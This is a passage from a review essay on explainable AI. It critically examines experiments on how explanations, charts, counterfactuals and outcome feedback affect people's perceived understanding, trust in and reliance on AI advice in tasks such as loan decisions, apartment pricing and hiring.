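A third possibility is that neither judgement affected the other. Both ratings came from the same person, on the same kind of scale, within seconds. Anything that raises all of a person's answers will make the two judgements look connected, which is called shared-method bias. Comparing each person's ratings with their other ratings, as Truss and colleagues did, removes the effect of lasting habits such as a fondness for high scores, but a reaction to the explanation itself could still raise both ratings.

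In a hypothetical study, an added explanation changes neither the actual understanding nor the actual trust of four viewers. Two of them like the explanation and, out of goodwill, raise both ratings by one point. The other two are indifferent and leave their ratings unchanged. The average gain is 0.5 on each question, and the slope relating changes in trust ratings to changes in understanding ratings is 1, because each person's two changes are identical. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the entire gain in trust, and the direct effect is zero. This looks like perfect mediation, although nobody's trust depended on understanding.

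Part of the real data raises the same suspicion. Participants who had seen both versions could probably guess that the one with more text was supposed to be better, so the researchers also analysed only the first seven displays each person saw, before anyone had seen a second version. Perceived understanding was 0.349 points higher among people who saw the explanations, almost the same difference as in the full analysis. Trust was only 0.095 points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce.

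Truss and colleagues attribute the non-significant difference in trust to lower precision, since this comparison uses half the data and compares different people. But the estimate also fell by more than half, and had it stayed at 0.256, it would have been significant even with the larger margin of error. The true effect could still be as large as 0.3, and among participants who passed every attention check, the first-round difference was 0.281, just short of significance. The rise in understanding is therefore fairly secure, but the rise in trust is firmly established only for people who could compare the two versions.

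The time that people spent on each page raises another doubt. The explanation of the circuit-board heatmap ran to nearly 200 words, which takes most people around 50 seconds to read. Half the participants spent less than 15 seconds on that page, including the time to enter their ratings, so many of them can only have skimmed the text. Yet perceived understanding rose more for this display than for any other, by 0.53 points. Perhaps the one or two sentences they did read clarified the chart, or perhaps seeing a tidy explanation was enough to make them feel they understood it, much as people overrate their understanding of a lock. In the October 2025 run, people spent about twice as long on the pages with explanations and their perceived understanding rose slightly more, so skimming can't account for all of the increase.

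The explanations could also have raised trust directly. According to the circuit-board explanation, heatmaps had raised human inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent, which is a reason to trust the display even for viewers who learn nothing about the model. Three of the seven explanations contained performance information, two of them favourable. Without those three displays, the gain in trust was still 0.224, so the performance information explains little of it. But the researchers had also instructed the language model to present the AI as a support for human decisions and to end each explanation with the practical benefits. All seven explanations were therefore mildly promotional, so excluding some of them can't show how much the promotional tone affected trust.

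Many of these viewers may not have been lay viewers. Fifty-nine percent said they used tools that explain AI at least weekly, and most had a university degree. Some may have misread the question and counted ordinary chatbots as such tools. The people who reported using these tools least gained most on both ratings, so a less experienced sample might show larger effects.

Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention check, but this more obvious concern matters less. Most of the failures were on one question, whether 2010 came after 1990. The researchers suspect that the question or its answer key was faulty, because most of those who got it wrong answered the other two correctly. In the full analysis, restricting the sample to the 75 changed the gains only slightly, to 0.38 for understanding and 0.28 for trust.

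The study also didn't test understanding, so its results don't show whether viewers understood the charts better or only felt that they did. Experiments that include such tests often find a gap between actual and perceived understanding.

### When perceived reliability seems to rise alone

Two studies from 2025 appear to show perceived reliability rising without perceived understanding. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) added explanations to Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by trying a few and using the results to choose what to try next. Its trust questionnaire scored reliability and competence separately from understanding and predictability. Compared with a baseline phase, people who received explanations rated the system as more reliable and competent, but scores for understanding and predictability did not rise overall.

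That would be a clear case of the judgements separating if understanding stayed the same. But rule-based explanations raised five of the six questionnaire scores, so understanding may have risen too for that format. Familiarity ratings also rose, as they probably would the second time people used any system, and this repeated use could also explain some of the rise in perceived reliability.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people choose the better of two photographed meals for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, participants first chose alone, then saw the AI's recommendation, and finally received one of six kinds of help, with 18 people in each group. In the group that saw the foods in the photographs outlined and labelled, ratings of the AI's reliability rose from 5.28 out of 7 before the task to 6.00 after it. Trust fell from 5.33 to 5.06, a change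 that could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues infer that people may find a system reliable "even without a clear understanding of its decision-making process".

Their data do not support this. The question before the task was about AI tools that participants already used, such as ChatGPT, and the question afterwards was about the meal adviser, so the "rise" may only mean that the meal adviser seemed more reliable than their usual chatbot. There is also no good evidence that the group felt lost. The researchers combined a question about understanding the explanation with one about confidence in the AI's choice. In their table, the group with the labelled photographs has the highest combined score of the six groups, 6.0 out of 7. In the article's text, they attribute that score to the group that received written explanations, but even if the table's labels are swapped, the photograph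 group still scored 5.4.

After the task, Chen and colleagues also asked participants how clear and understandable the AI's help had been. They report the answers as "complexity", which is misleading because 7 on their scale means "very simple". Across the six groups, average clarity and average reliability correlate at 0.87. The group with the lowest clarity rating (4.06) also had the lowest reliability rating (4.33), and it was the only one in which trust fell significantly. Without that group the correlation drops to 0.71, and averages from 18 people are imprecise. Still, the pattern resembles the one across the seven charts, where people also trusted the output most when they found it easiest to understand.

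### When people have to choose

People may want an AI system to be both understandable and accurate, yet be willing to give up one for the other. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of this question, with a total of 2,475 people, conducted before most people had used a chatbot. In the first, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that the AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. The researchers repeated the survey with representative samples in the United States and Britain, replacing "explainable" with "understandable", and the average ratings were almost identical, at 3.70 and 3.68.

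High accuracy barely reduced this wish for explanations. When 261 people rated AI systems that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, they considered explanations slightly less important for the more accurate ones. Even at 90 percent, the average importance rating was at least 3.72.

People answered differently when they had to choose between accuracy and explainability. Nussberger and colleagues gave 112 people a slider with a completely accurate but unexplainable AI at one end and a completely explainable but inaccurate one at the other. On average, people favoured accuracy, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many must have preferred explainability. The preference for accuracy was stronger when the stakes were high, which is also when people had said that explanations mattered most. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a representative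 sample of 1,344 Americans, each of whom saw only high-stakes or only low-stakes cases. The preference for accuracy was about as strong as before, but the stakes now made almost no difference.

These results are compatible with the close link between understanding and trust in the chart ratings. Nussberger and colleagues told people how accurate each system was, so nobody had to infer it from a display. Someone who sees a heatmap with no accuracy figure has less evidence, and may treat a clear explanation as a sign of a good system. If so, the link between perceived understanding and perceived reliability should weaken once viewers have good evidence of a system's accuracy.

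The surveys may overstate how readily people would give up explanations, because the choices were hypothetical and the instructions defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which is hard to reject. Nussberger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who found a joke-recommending AI opaque avoided relying on it, even though they knew it was more accurate than humans.

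## Experiments that change readability and leave the predictions alone

Suppose the bank randomly shows some loan applicants the purple and green bars and others a plainer chart. The same system makes the decisions for both groups. If the group with the plainer chart trusts the system more, the chart is the likely cause, because the system is no better for them and random assignment spreads trusting and suspicious people across both groups.

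Truss and colleagues compared charts with and without written explanations in much this way, but collected only ratings. Other researchers have kept the predictions identical and recorded what people did with them. A few have also tested how well people understood the system.

However, displays that show the same predictions can differ in how much information they give. A display that reveals a model's arithmetic reads differently and also contains more information. An experiment can show that such a display changed people's trust without showing which of its features caused the change.

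### Easier to predict, but no more closely followed

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the early landmark, reports four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a simple model. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it predicted $1,015,000, which the display rounded to $1 million.

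Some participants saw this arithmetic, and others saw only the predicted price. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while the other used eight facts about the apartment, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. That made four displays, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments.

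In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, rated their confidence that it was right, and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers could therefore compare tested understanding, perceived reliability and reliance in the same people.

The visible two-fact model was the easiest to predict. Judging by the reported test statistic, people who saw it predicted it better than the other three groups predicted theirs by about 0.9 standard deviations (the typical spread between participants), a large difference. They were also slightly more confident that the model was right than people who saw the hidden eight-fact model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they did not follow it more closely. Their own estimates were about as far from the model's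 as the other group's were, and the experiment was large enough that a difference of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation is unlikely.

A second experiment with 750 people used prices scaled down to the level of an ordinary American town. The advantage in predicting the model was just as large, and people again followed the two models equally closely. This time the difference in confidence was too small to distinguish from chance. Across the two experiments, a large gain in tested understanding brought at most a small gain in perceived reliability and no detectable gain in reliance. Participants would have been more accurate on typical apartments if they had copied the model's predictions.

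The third experiment complicates this. Its 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard of any model, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's predictions. The researchers could then calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

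Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues again found no significant difference between the visible two-fact model and the hidden eight-fact one. But that comparison changes both the number of facts and whether people can see the arithmetic. Their fuller analysis separates the two. Judging by its test statistics, people who saw the arithmetic moved further towards the model than people who didn't, and chance alone would produce so large a difference only about 1 time in 1,000. In the first experiment, seeing the arithmetic had apparently made people follow the model slightly less. So visibility may affect reliance, but the effect is small and its direction seems to depend on the procedure.

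### Missing the large mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the expectation that people who understand a model will notice when it goes wrong. They invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, of which $1.05 million came from the bathrooms. A sensible person would suspect that this was too high, because buyers would not pay that much for two extra bathrooms.

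In three of the four experiments, people who could see the arithmetic corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics.

| Experiment | What people did before their final estimate | Shortfall in correction when the model was visible |
|---|---|---|
| First (New York prices) | Guessed the model's prediction | 0.19 |
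| Second (scaled-down prices) | Guessed the model's prediction | 0.34 |
| Third | Made their own estimate without the model | 0.01 |
| Fourth, no warning | Saw the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| Fourth, with a warning | Saw the prediction and a note that the apartment was unusual | 0.00 |

The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they showed half of the 800 participants a red message stating that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The shortfall disappeared for this apartment. For an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a small difference remained that could easily have been due to chance.

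A competing explanation was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one already has in mind. People who understood the model could guess its inflated price in advance, and that guess may have pulled their own estimates upwards. Anchoring could have contributed in the first two experiments, but it can't be the whole explanation, because nobody guessed the model's output in the fourth and the shortfall was just as large. There was no shortfall in the third experiment, which also fits the distraction explanation, since people had already studied each apartment on its own.

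Extra information caused a similar problem in a more recent experiment, this time with an explanation that could have revealed the error. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate how well six fictional applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score, supposedly from an algorithm. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40 percent too low for the other three. The researchers had based the accurate scores on ratings by graduate students in organisational psychology.

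Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how the applicant's grades, experience and skills had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the bars with the CV. In one chart, for example, an above-average final grade greatly lowered the score.

The charts raised agreement with statements such as "I understand how the algorithm works" from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale. They made no detectable difference to trust or to the system's perceived competence. But they increased reliance on wrong scores, with people who had the charts staying closer to those scores than people who didn't. When the scores were right, the charts made little difference to reliance.

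Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that the charts would expose the errors. They found the opposite effect, but in an analysis they had not planned, so it needs repeating. Still, the result is a problem for treating the three measures as interchangeable, because viewers felt that they understood more, thought the system no better than before, and followed its mistakes more closely.

### Feedback on results

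A viewer can also judge a system by whether its predictions come true. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared this kind of evidence with explanations. In two experiments, with 800 and 711 people, participants read about a couple who had met at a speed-dating event, then estimated how likely the couple was to want a second date. Next, they saw an AI system's prediction and could revise their estimate. The system was about 79 percent accurate. Participants did this for twelve couples, the first two as practice.

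Some people saw only the prediction. Others also saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most, either across all the system's predictions (calculated with SHAP) or for the couple being judged (calculated with LIME). After each final estimate, half of each group learned whether the couple had wanted to meet again (outcome feedback).

The table gives the change in weight of advice, in standard deviations, compared with seeing the prediction alone. Each estimate is the midpoint of the reported 95 percent confidence interval, shown in brackets.

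| What people saw besides the prediction | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |
| SHAP chart | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) |
| LIME chart | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that explanations had no robust effect on trust, although all four estimates for the charts are positive. In the combined data, whether these effects are statistically significant depends on which cases the researchers drop for starting too close to the AI's prediction. Under their original plan, which dropped only the closest cases, the LIME chart's effect is just significant and the SHAP chart's is not. Under a slightly stricter rule, neither is significant. The charts probably increased reliance a little, by perhaps half as much as feedback did.

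The experiments are a weaker test of understanding than the title suggests. When participants rated at the end how easy the AI system was to understand, the average was above 4 out of 5 in eleven of the twelve groups, including those who had seen no chart. It was slightly below 4 in the remaining group, which had both feedback and the LIME chart. If the charts did not make people feel that they understood the system better, the experiments can't show how trust changes when that feeling grows.

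Feedback could lower trust as well as raise it. In an exploratory analysis, people who had done worse by following the AI relied on it less for the next couple. The overall effect was positive because the AI was usually more accurate than the participants' own estimates, which meant good experiences outnumbered bad ones. With a worse system, the same feedback should lower reliance, which is what a designer should want.

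Surveys by Nussberger and colleagues suggested that viewers might use a clear explanation as a substitute for evidence of accuracy. If they do, explanations should matter less to people who get feedback. Ahn and colleagues found no sign of such a reduction, but their confidence intervals are wide enough to include a sizeable one.

Even without feedback, people can spot some errors by comparing an output with what they already know. In the hiring experiment, the researchers changed the predictions themselves, so the results help show how much perceived reliability changes when actual reliability does. When the scores were 40 percent too low, ratings of how unexpected they were rose from 2.74 to 3.36 out of 5, and trust fell from 2.97 to 2.53. Yet perceived competence fell only slightly, from 2.89 to 2.71.

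Based on a mediation analysis, Hunsicker and colleagues attribute the whole drop in trust and perceived competence to violated expectations. But participants rated their surprise and their trust at the same time, so the analysis is open to the same doubts as the one that linked understanding to trust in the chart ratings. People may instead have noticed a bad score, trusted it less for that reason, and then described it as unexpected.

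### One model written in two ways

Adding a chart or revealing coefficients also gives people more information, so a cleaner experiment would change only how a model is written. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman (2024) did this in *What do we even know about interpretability?* by presenting one model in two logically equivalent forms.

For example, an invented loan model can be written as a score or as a rule. In the score form, an applicant gets 2 points for a clean credit history, 1 for an income above €40,000 and 1 for a guarantor, and the model approves anyone with at least 3 points. In the rule form, it approves anyone who has a clean history and an income above €40,000, or a clean history and a guarantor. The two forms approve exactly the same people, since an applicant without a clean history can get at most 2 points.

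People relied more on the score form, and it led them into more serious errors. The researchers then made the score form look more complicated by replacing its whole numbers with awkward decimals. In the invented example, the points might become 2.13, 1.07 and 0.96, with a threshold of 3.05, and the approvals would still be identical. After this change, people behaved much as they did with the rules.

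Here people relied less on the display that looked harder, which helped them because they had been relying too much on the easier one. The result fits the fluency theory better than the guru effect, which would predict more deference to the version with decimals. But lower reliance doesn't necessarily mean that people judged the harder version less reliable. They may have thought it just as accurate and followed it less because it took more work to apply.

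A related experiment in *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) compared interpretable models with a hidden one and accounted for people's prior beliefs. Interpretable models could lead people to rely on the advice more than the evidence justified, and the amount of overreliance differed between models that experts would call equally interpretable. The category "interpretable" is therefore too broad to predict how a display will affect reliance.

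The apartment experiments offer some further evidence that people rely less on displays that are hard to read. The visible eight-fact model showed the most information, and people found it the hardest to predict. In the first two experiments, they also departed further from its prices than from those in the other three displays, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the data. Another possible explanation is that people understood the display and trusted the model less because it subtracted money for each extra room. The subtraction had a statistical reason (the number of rooms overlaps with the number of bedrooms), but it looks like a mistake to a lay viewer.

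### A harder explanation that seemed to work better

The loan experiment by Cau and Spano looks like the clearest case of readability and usefulness moving in opposite directions. Each participant saw one of six displays. One showed the application alone, and another showed it with the AI's recommendation. The other four added an explanation, which was a SHAP chart, a rule, three similar applications, or the counterfactual table of altered applications.

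People rated the counterfactual table as harder to understand than the SHAP chart. They also rated the AI's recommendation, confidence and accuracy as harder to understand when shown with the table than without any explanation. Yet Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals improved decisions and increased reliance when the AI was right.

The evidence for better decisions is suggestive. Compared with having no AI help, the counterfactual table multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 1.5. This result had a p-value of 1.5 percent, which missed the strict 1 percent threshold Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The SHAP chart multiplied the odds by about 1.4. The less readable display therefore did about as well as the more readable one, and the experiment gives no reason to think it led to better decisions.

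The claim about reliance needs even more care because it rests on a statistical interaction, which is how much an effect differs between two situations. Counterfactuals raised agreement with the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong. This could be because people accepted more correct advice or because they rejected more incorrect advice.

The coefficients for accuracy support the second explanation. The counterfactual table raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the AI was wrong, and by practically nothing (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03) when the AI was right. An increase of 0.87 multiplies the odds by about 2.4, so if 20 percent of people would have decided correctly without the table when the AI was wrong, about 37 percent would with it.

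That would be a more useful effect than the one Cau and Spano describe, since rejecting bad advice is the hard part. Perhaps seeing altered applications made people think about which details ought to matter. But this was an exploratory analysis with about 48 people per display, and only three of the eight loan requests had wrong advice. The table of similar applications looked almost the same as the counterfactual table but had no measurable effect, so if the benefit is real, it probably came from the counterfactual table's content rather than its layout or difficulty.

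Cau and Spano did not collect ratings of reliability or trust, so it was readability and the quality of decisions that moved in opposite directions. One participant's comment hints at how someone might understand an output without believing it reliable. The participant said that the counterfactual table was a great help, but that it was difficult to trust without knowing how the AI worked inside.

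The confidence score, a much plainer part of the display, was more strongly associated with reliance. Participants who received advice agreed with it about 84 percent of the time when the AI's confidence score was high and 61 percent of the time when it was low. When high-confidence advice was wrong, they still agreed with it 79 percent of the time. The high and low scores appeared on different loan requests, so the score may not account for the whole gap. These participants decided 52 percent of the requests correctly, while always following the AI would have got 62.5 percent right.

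In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested interval counterfactuals with 236 people estimating house prices. An ordinary counterfactual gives a single value, such as the 140 square metres a house would need to pass a certain price, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 130 to 150 square metres. The other groups saw either importance scores for each feature or no explanation.

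When they could see the AI's prediction, people who had the intervals estimated prices more accurately than those with no explanation. When they later had to choose between the AI's estimate and their own, they also chose the AI's more often. Ordinary counterfactuals and importance scores made no significant difference compared with no explanation. Röber and colleagues call this clear evidence that intervals are superior, although they found no significant differences between the types of explanation, and ordinary counterfactuals reduced the error by about three-quarters as much as intervals did.

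They also treat a smaller price error as a sign of understanding the model, but participants could reduce their error by copying the AI's prediction, which was on the screen. The second part was a better test because participants had to guess the AI's predictions for new houses without seeing any predictions or explanations. All four groups did about equally well. So intervals appear to have increased reliance without improving measured understanding, and the increase disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house.

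Viewers shown counterfactuals were better at rejecting bad advice in one experiment and more willing to hand over the decision in the other. The two tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the reason for this contrast, but neither experiment supports a general rule that viewers rely more on explanations they find easier to understand.

### Opposite effects that can cancel out

An explanation may help people check AI advice but also make them less inclined to check it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for both effects among 200 people classifying prices with AI advice. Half also saw an explanation of how each case's features had affected the recommendation.

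The researchers counted two ways advice can change a decision. In a positive consultation, someone switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and in a negative consultation, someone switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Counting these switches separates harmful reliance from cases where a person and the AI happen to make the same mistake.

Explanations made the system seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent made fewer bad switches, other things being equal. But they also thought the AI was more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more bad switches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the better checking prevents four bad switches per hundred decisions, while the added trust and the shift in responsibility cause five. A researcher could easily mistake the net effect of one extra bad switch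 for no effect.

Matschak and colleagues found no comparable pattern for good switches. If this result holds, explanations in this setting gave people more reasons to accept wrong advice without helping them accept right advice.

The theories of fluency and expertise leave out responsibility. A loan officer who feels that the system is now answerable for the decision may check its output less, and so rely on it more, without judging it any more reliable. The hiring experiment showed this pattern for wrong scores, though nobody has shown that responsibility caused it.

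As in the earlier mediation analyses, the researchers varied only the explanation. People inclined to defer to machines may see them as transparent, competent and responsible, and also make more bad switches, without any of these attitudes causing another. To establish the causal route, researchers would have to change perceived competence or responsibility separately, such as by telling some participants that they alone would be held responsible for mistakes.

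### Prediction, explanation and time

In most of these experiments, the AI's prediction did far more for people's accuracy than anything shown with it. Ahn and colleagues measured how much participants' errors shrank after they saw the AI's predictions:

| Display | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| Prediction and SHAP chart | 17.0% | 22.1% |
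| Prediction and LIME chart | 15.8% | 21.4% |

The charts added about one to four percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Even feedback clearly improved accuracy in only one of the two experiments, although it increased reliance in both. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues likewise found that having any model helped people price typical apartments, while the choice of display mattered much less. The main exception was the crowded eight-fact display, which made people less accurate than the other three displays did.

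Participants with a model priced one apartment less accurately than participants without one, because a bad prediction pulled their estimates upwards. The apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-fact model put it at $1.19 million. The way a model is displayed can make only a limited difference to accuracy when most of the benefit and harm comes from its prediction.

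These findings also cover only people's first encounters with a system, which they never used again. Participants took about 13 minutes on average in the hiring experiment, 18 in the loan experiment and 25 in the interval experiment, and judged between six and a few dozen cases. A loan officer who uses the same chart every day for a year might stop looking at it, or might learn to read it quickly, which would remove most of the difference between an easy display and a hard one.

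She would also find out which loans went bad. Ahn and colleagues could detect people adjusting their reliance from one couple to the next, so a year of results might outweigh any first impression from the chart. That impression might last, though, if the results arrive late or never, and nobody learns whether the applicants the bank turns away would have repaid.

Participants also could not decline to use the system. They could ignore its advice, but the advice stayed on the screen and the researchers paid them to finish. Outside an experiment, people who dislike an unreadable display may never start using the system, or may stop in the first week. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues raise the possibility that a simple visible model could do more good than a hidden one, even if people followed it no more closely, if more people were willing to adopt it.

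## Experiments that check what viewers understood

In the hiring experiment, bar charts made people feel that they understood the algorithm better, but the researchers did not test whether they did. Other researchers ask people how well they understand a display and then test them on it. Still others show people empty or made-up explanations. If these raise trust, it can't be because viewers learned how the system works. Most of this research dates from before 2025 and used simpler systems than people use today.

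### Reading more into a display than it contains

A good comprehension quiz can catch people who "learn" things that an explanation doesn't contain. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), gave such a quiz to 200 people in Britain, about four-fifths of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants read about models that use seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone has a high or low risk of a disease. Each person saw four kinds of explanation:

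- a bar chart of how much the model relied on each measurement overall
- a map of how one person's prediction would change if two of the measurements changed
- a counterfactual explanation, such as "Had your Glucose been 150 and BMI been 30", the prediction would have been low risk
- the model itself, either as a formula with a table of weights or as a tree of yes-or-no questions

After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second. For the bar chart, an example of the second kind was "increasing one's BMI and Insulin would increase the predicted risk of having Diabetes". The bars showed how important BMI and insulin were, but not whether they raised or lowered the predicted risk, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

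The percentages marked "about" in the table are estimates from the article's regression coefficients. The last column compares ratings of how easy each explanation was to understand, on a seven-point scale.

| Explanation | Correct when the explanation settled the statement | Correct when it did not | Rated ease, compared with the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% | +2.3 |
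| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% | +1.8 |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% | +1.4 |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% | 0 |

Participants judged fairly well which displays were easy to understand, since they rated the map and the bar chart easiest and did best on questions about the information these contained. But they also drew conclusions that neither display supported. With three of the four explanations, they noticed that information was missing less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the three answers.

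Xuan and colleagues conclude that the most comprehensible explanations are also the most misleading, but their data support a narrower claim. People were significantly better at spotting missing information with counterfactuals than with any other explanation, but their performance with the map and the bar chart did not differ significantly from their performance with the model itself. The model was by far the hardest to understand, and people still read too much into it. If people simply read more into whatever was easier to understand, they should have read the least into the model.

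The comparison between the map and the counterfactual is the most informative because both were tested with the same unsettled statement, that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors. About 76 percent of people got this wrong with the map and 61 percent with the counterfactual. The map may have been more misleading because it gave each of the two measurements its own axis, which made them look more important than the other factors.

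Confusion could also explain the counterfactual's better result, though. A person who is lost may choose "cannot infer" for both statements, and so be right about the second for the wrong reason. Across the quiz, participants chose this answer about 28 percent of the time when it was correct and 19 percent of the time when it wasn't, so they didn't distinguish the two cases very well. Some of the statements that the counterfactual was supposed to settle were also debatable. One was about what would happen at a glucose level of 160 and a BMI of 35, and a careful reader could object that a sentence about 150 and 30 doesn't settle that.

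General knowledge may also have misled people. Most people have heard that a high BMI increases the risk of diabetes, so they could have called the statement about the bar chart true without looking at the chart. That would still be a mistake about the model, but the chart would not have caused it.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They averaged 72 on statements that the explanation settled, and got 64 percent of those right. On statements it did not settle, they averaged 67 but got only about 28 percent right. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly chose "true" or "false" were significantly more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". Xuan and colleagues describe this as overconfidence among people who misread the explanation. The difference could partly come from the answer options, since people who feel unsure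 tend to choose "cannot infer", but the high average confidence is harder to explain that way.

Someone who understands what an explanation contains doesn't necessarily notice what it leaves out. Participants who scored higher on the settled statements did not do significantly better on the unsettled ones. A researcher who asked only about the map's contents would have concluded that 85 percent of people understood it.

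Showing people the whole model doesn't ensure that they can work out its output either. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to calculate a model's output by hand and then say what it would be after a small change to the input. People's answers became less accurate as the number of steps in the calculation grew.

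Participants in the British quiz often applied a fact about the whole model to a single case, but people also make the opposite mistake. In *I think I get your point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who viewed explanations of individual predictions. Xuan and colleagues report that these people drew conclusions about the whole model from the explanations and overestimated how much they had understood. The loan applicant would make this mistake if she decided from her own chart that income matters most for everybody, since the bank's system might refuse most other people because of their credit history.

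Xuan and colleagues did not measure how over-reading affects trust. An applicant who wrongly thinks her chart covers the whole model may find the system more convincing or reject it because of a rule it doesn't use.

### When people learn their scores

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate their understanding before a test, after it, and after learning how they had done. About 950 people took part in 19 small studies of explanations for image-recognition systems. Some saw heatmaps, while others saw explanations that matched parts of a photograph, such as a bird's wing, with similar parts of the system's training photographs.

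In one test, participants saw a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers left out the names of the predicted species or objects, so people had to rely on the explanation. Averaged over six combinations of explanation and image set, they accepted 71 percent of the right predictions and 60 percent of the wrong ones. With one type of heatmap for birds, the figures were 72 and 67 percent, so the heatmap barely helped people tell a right prediction from a wrong one.

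Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations make people believe predictions. However, they had no comparison group that saw predictions without explanations. People who assume an AI system is usually right would also accept most of its mistakes, whatever it displayed. The results show that the explanations did little to expose errors, but not that they made people more trusting.

In a harder test, people saw four possible predictions side by side, each with its explanation, and had to choose the correct one. The bird heatmaps were useful mainly when the system's own prediction was right. People then chose correctly 71 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent when the system was wrong, which is about what they would have got by guessing.

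Before the test, participants rated their understanding at 3.7 on average, on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average was 3.8 after the test and fell to 3.5 after they saw their scores. Several participants said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

In the original research on zips and locks, just trying to explain the devices showed people the gaps in their understanding. Judging bird photographs doesn't seem to have had that effect. A person can pick one of four heatmaps and move on without any sign of being wrong, so people lowered their ratings only when the researchers told them their scores. The drop was small even then, about a third of the typical spread between participants.

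But a poor score doesn't always mean that someone misunderstood the explanation. One system classified birds using a tree of yes-or-no questions. Participants answered 86.5 percent of the practice questions about a simple tree correctly, so most of them understood how such trees work. Yet they did no better than chance at judging whether the system's predictions were right. They may have been right to rate their understanding highly, while the explanation lacked the information they needed to detect a mistake. They would then have lowered their ratings afterwards more out of disappointment than because they had found gaps in their understanding.

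At the end of the study, Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for automatic grocery checkouts and 10.9 points for self-driving cars. They answered after learning how badly they had done with the explanations, so they apparently valued explanations for some reason other than catching errors themselves, perhaps so that somebody could investigate if things went wrong.

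This pattern differs from the surveys by Nussberger and colleagues, in which higher stakes either strengthened people's preference for accuracy over explanations or made almost no difference. The way Kim and colleagues asked the question may explain the difference. Someone who would demand more accuracy from any system that drives a car may have written down a higher number without meaning that explanations matter more for driving. The 6 to 11 points also reflect only what people said, as nobody had to use a less accurate system to keep the explanations.

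### How perceived and tested understanding relate to reliance

People may feel that they understand an AI system and still fail a test of that understanding, so it matters whether the feeling or the test score goes with their willingness to follow advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured both. Its 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right about seven of them. One group saw only the advice. Another could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP charts and counterfactuals. The other three groups got the same kinds of explanation through a chatbot. Two of the chatbots followed a script, and the third ran on GPT-4, an older language model.

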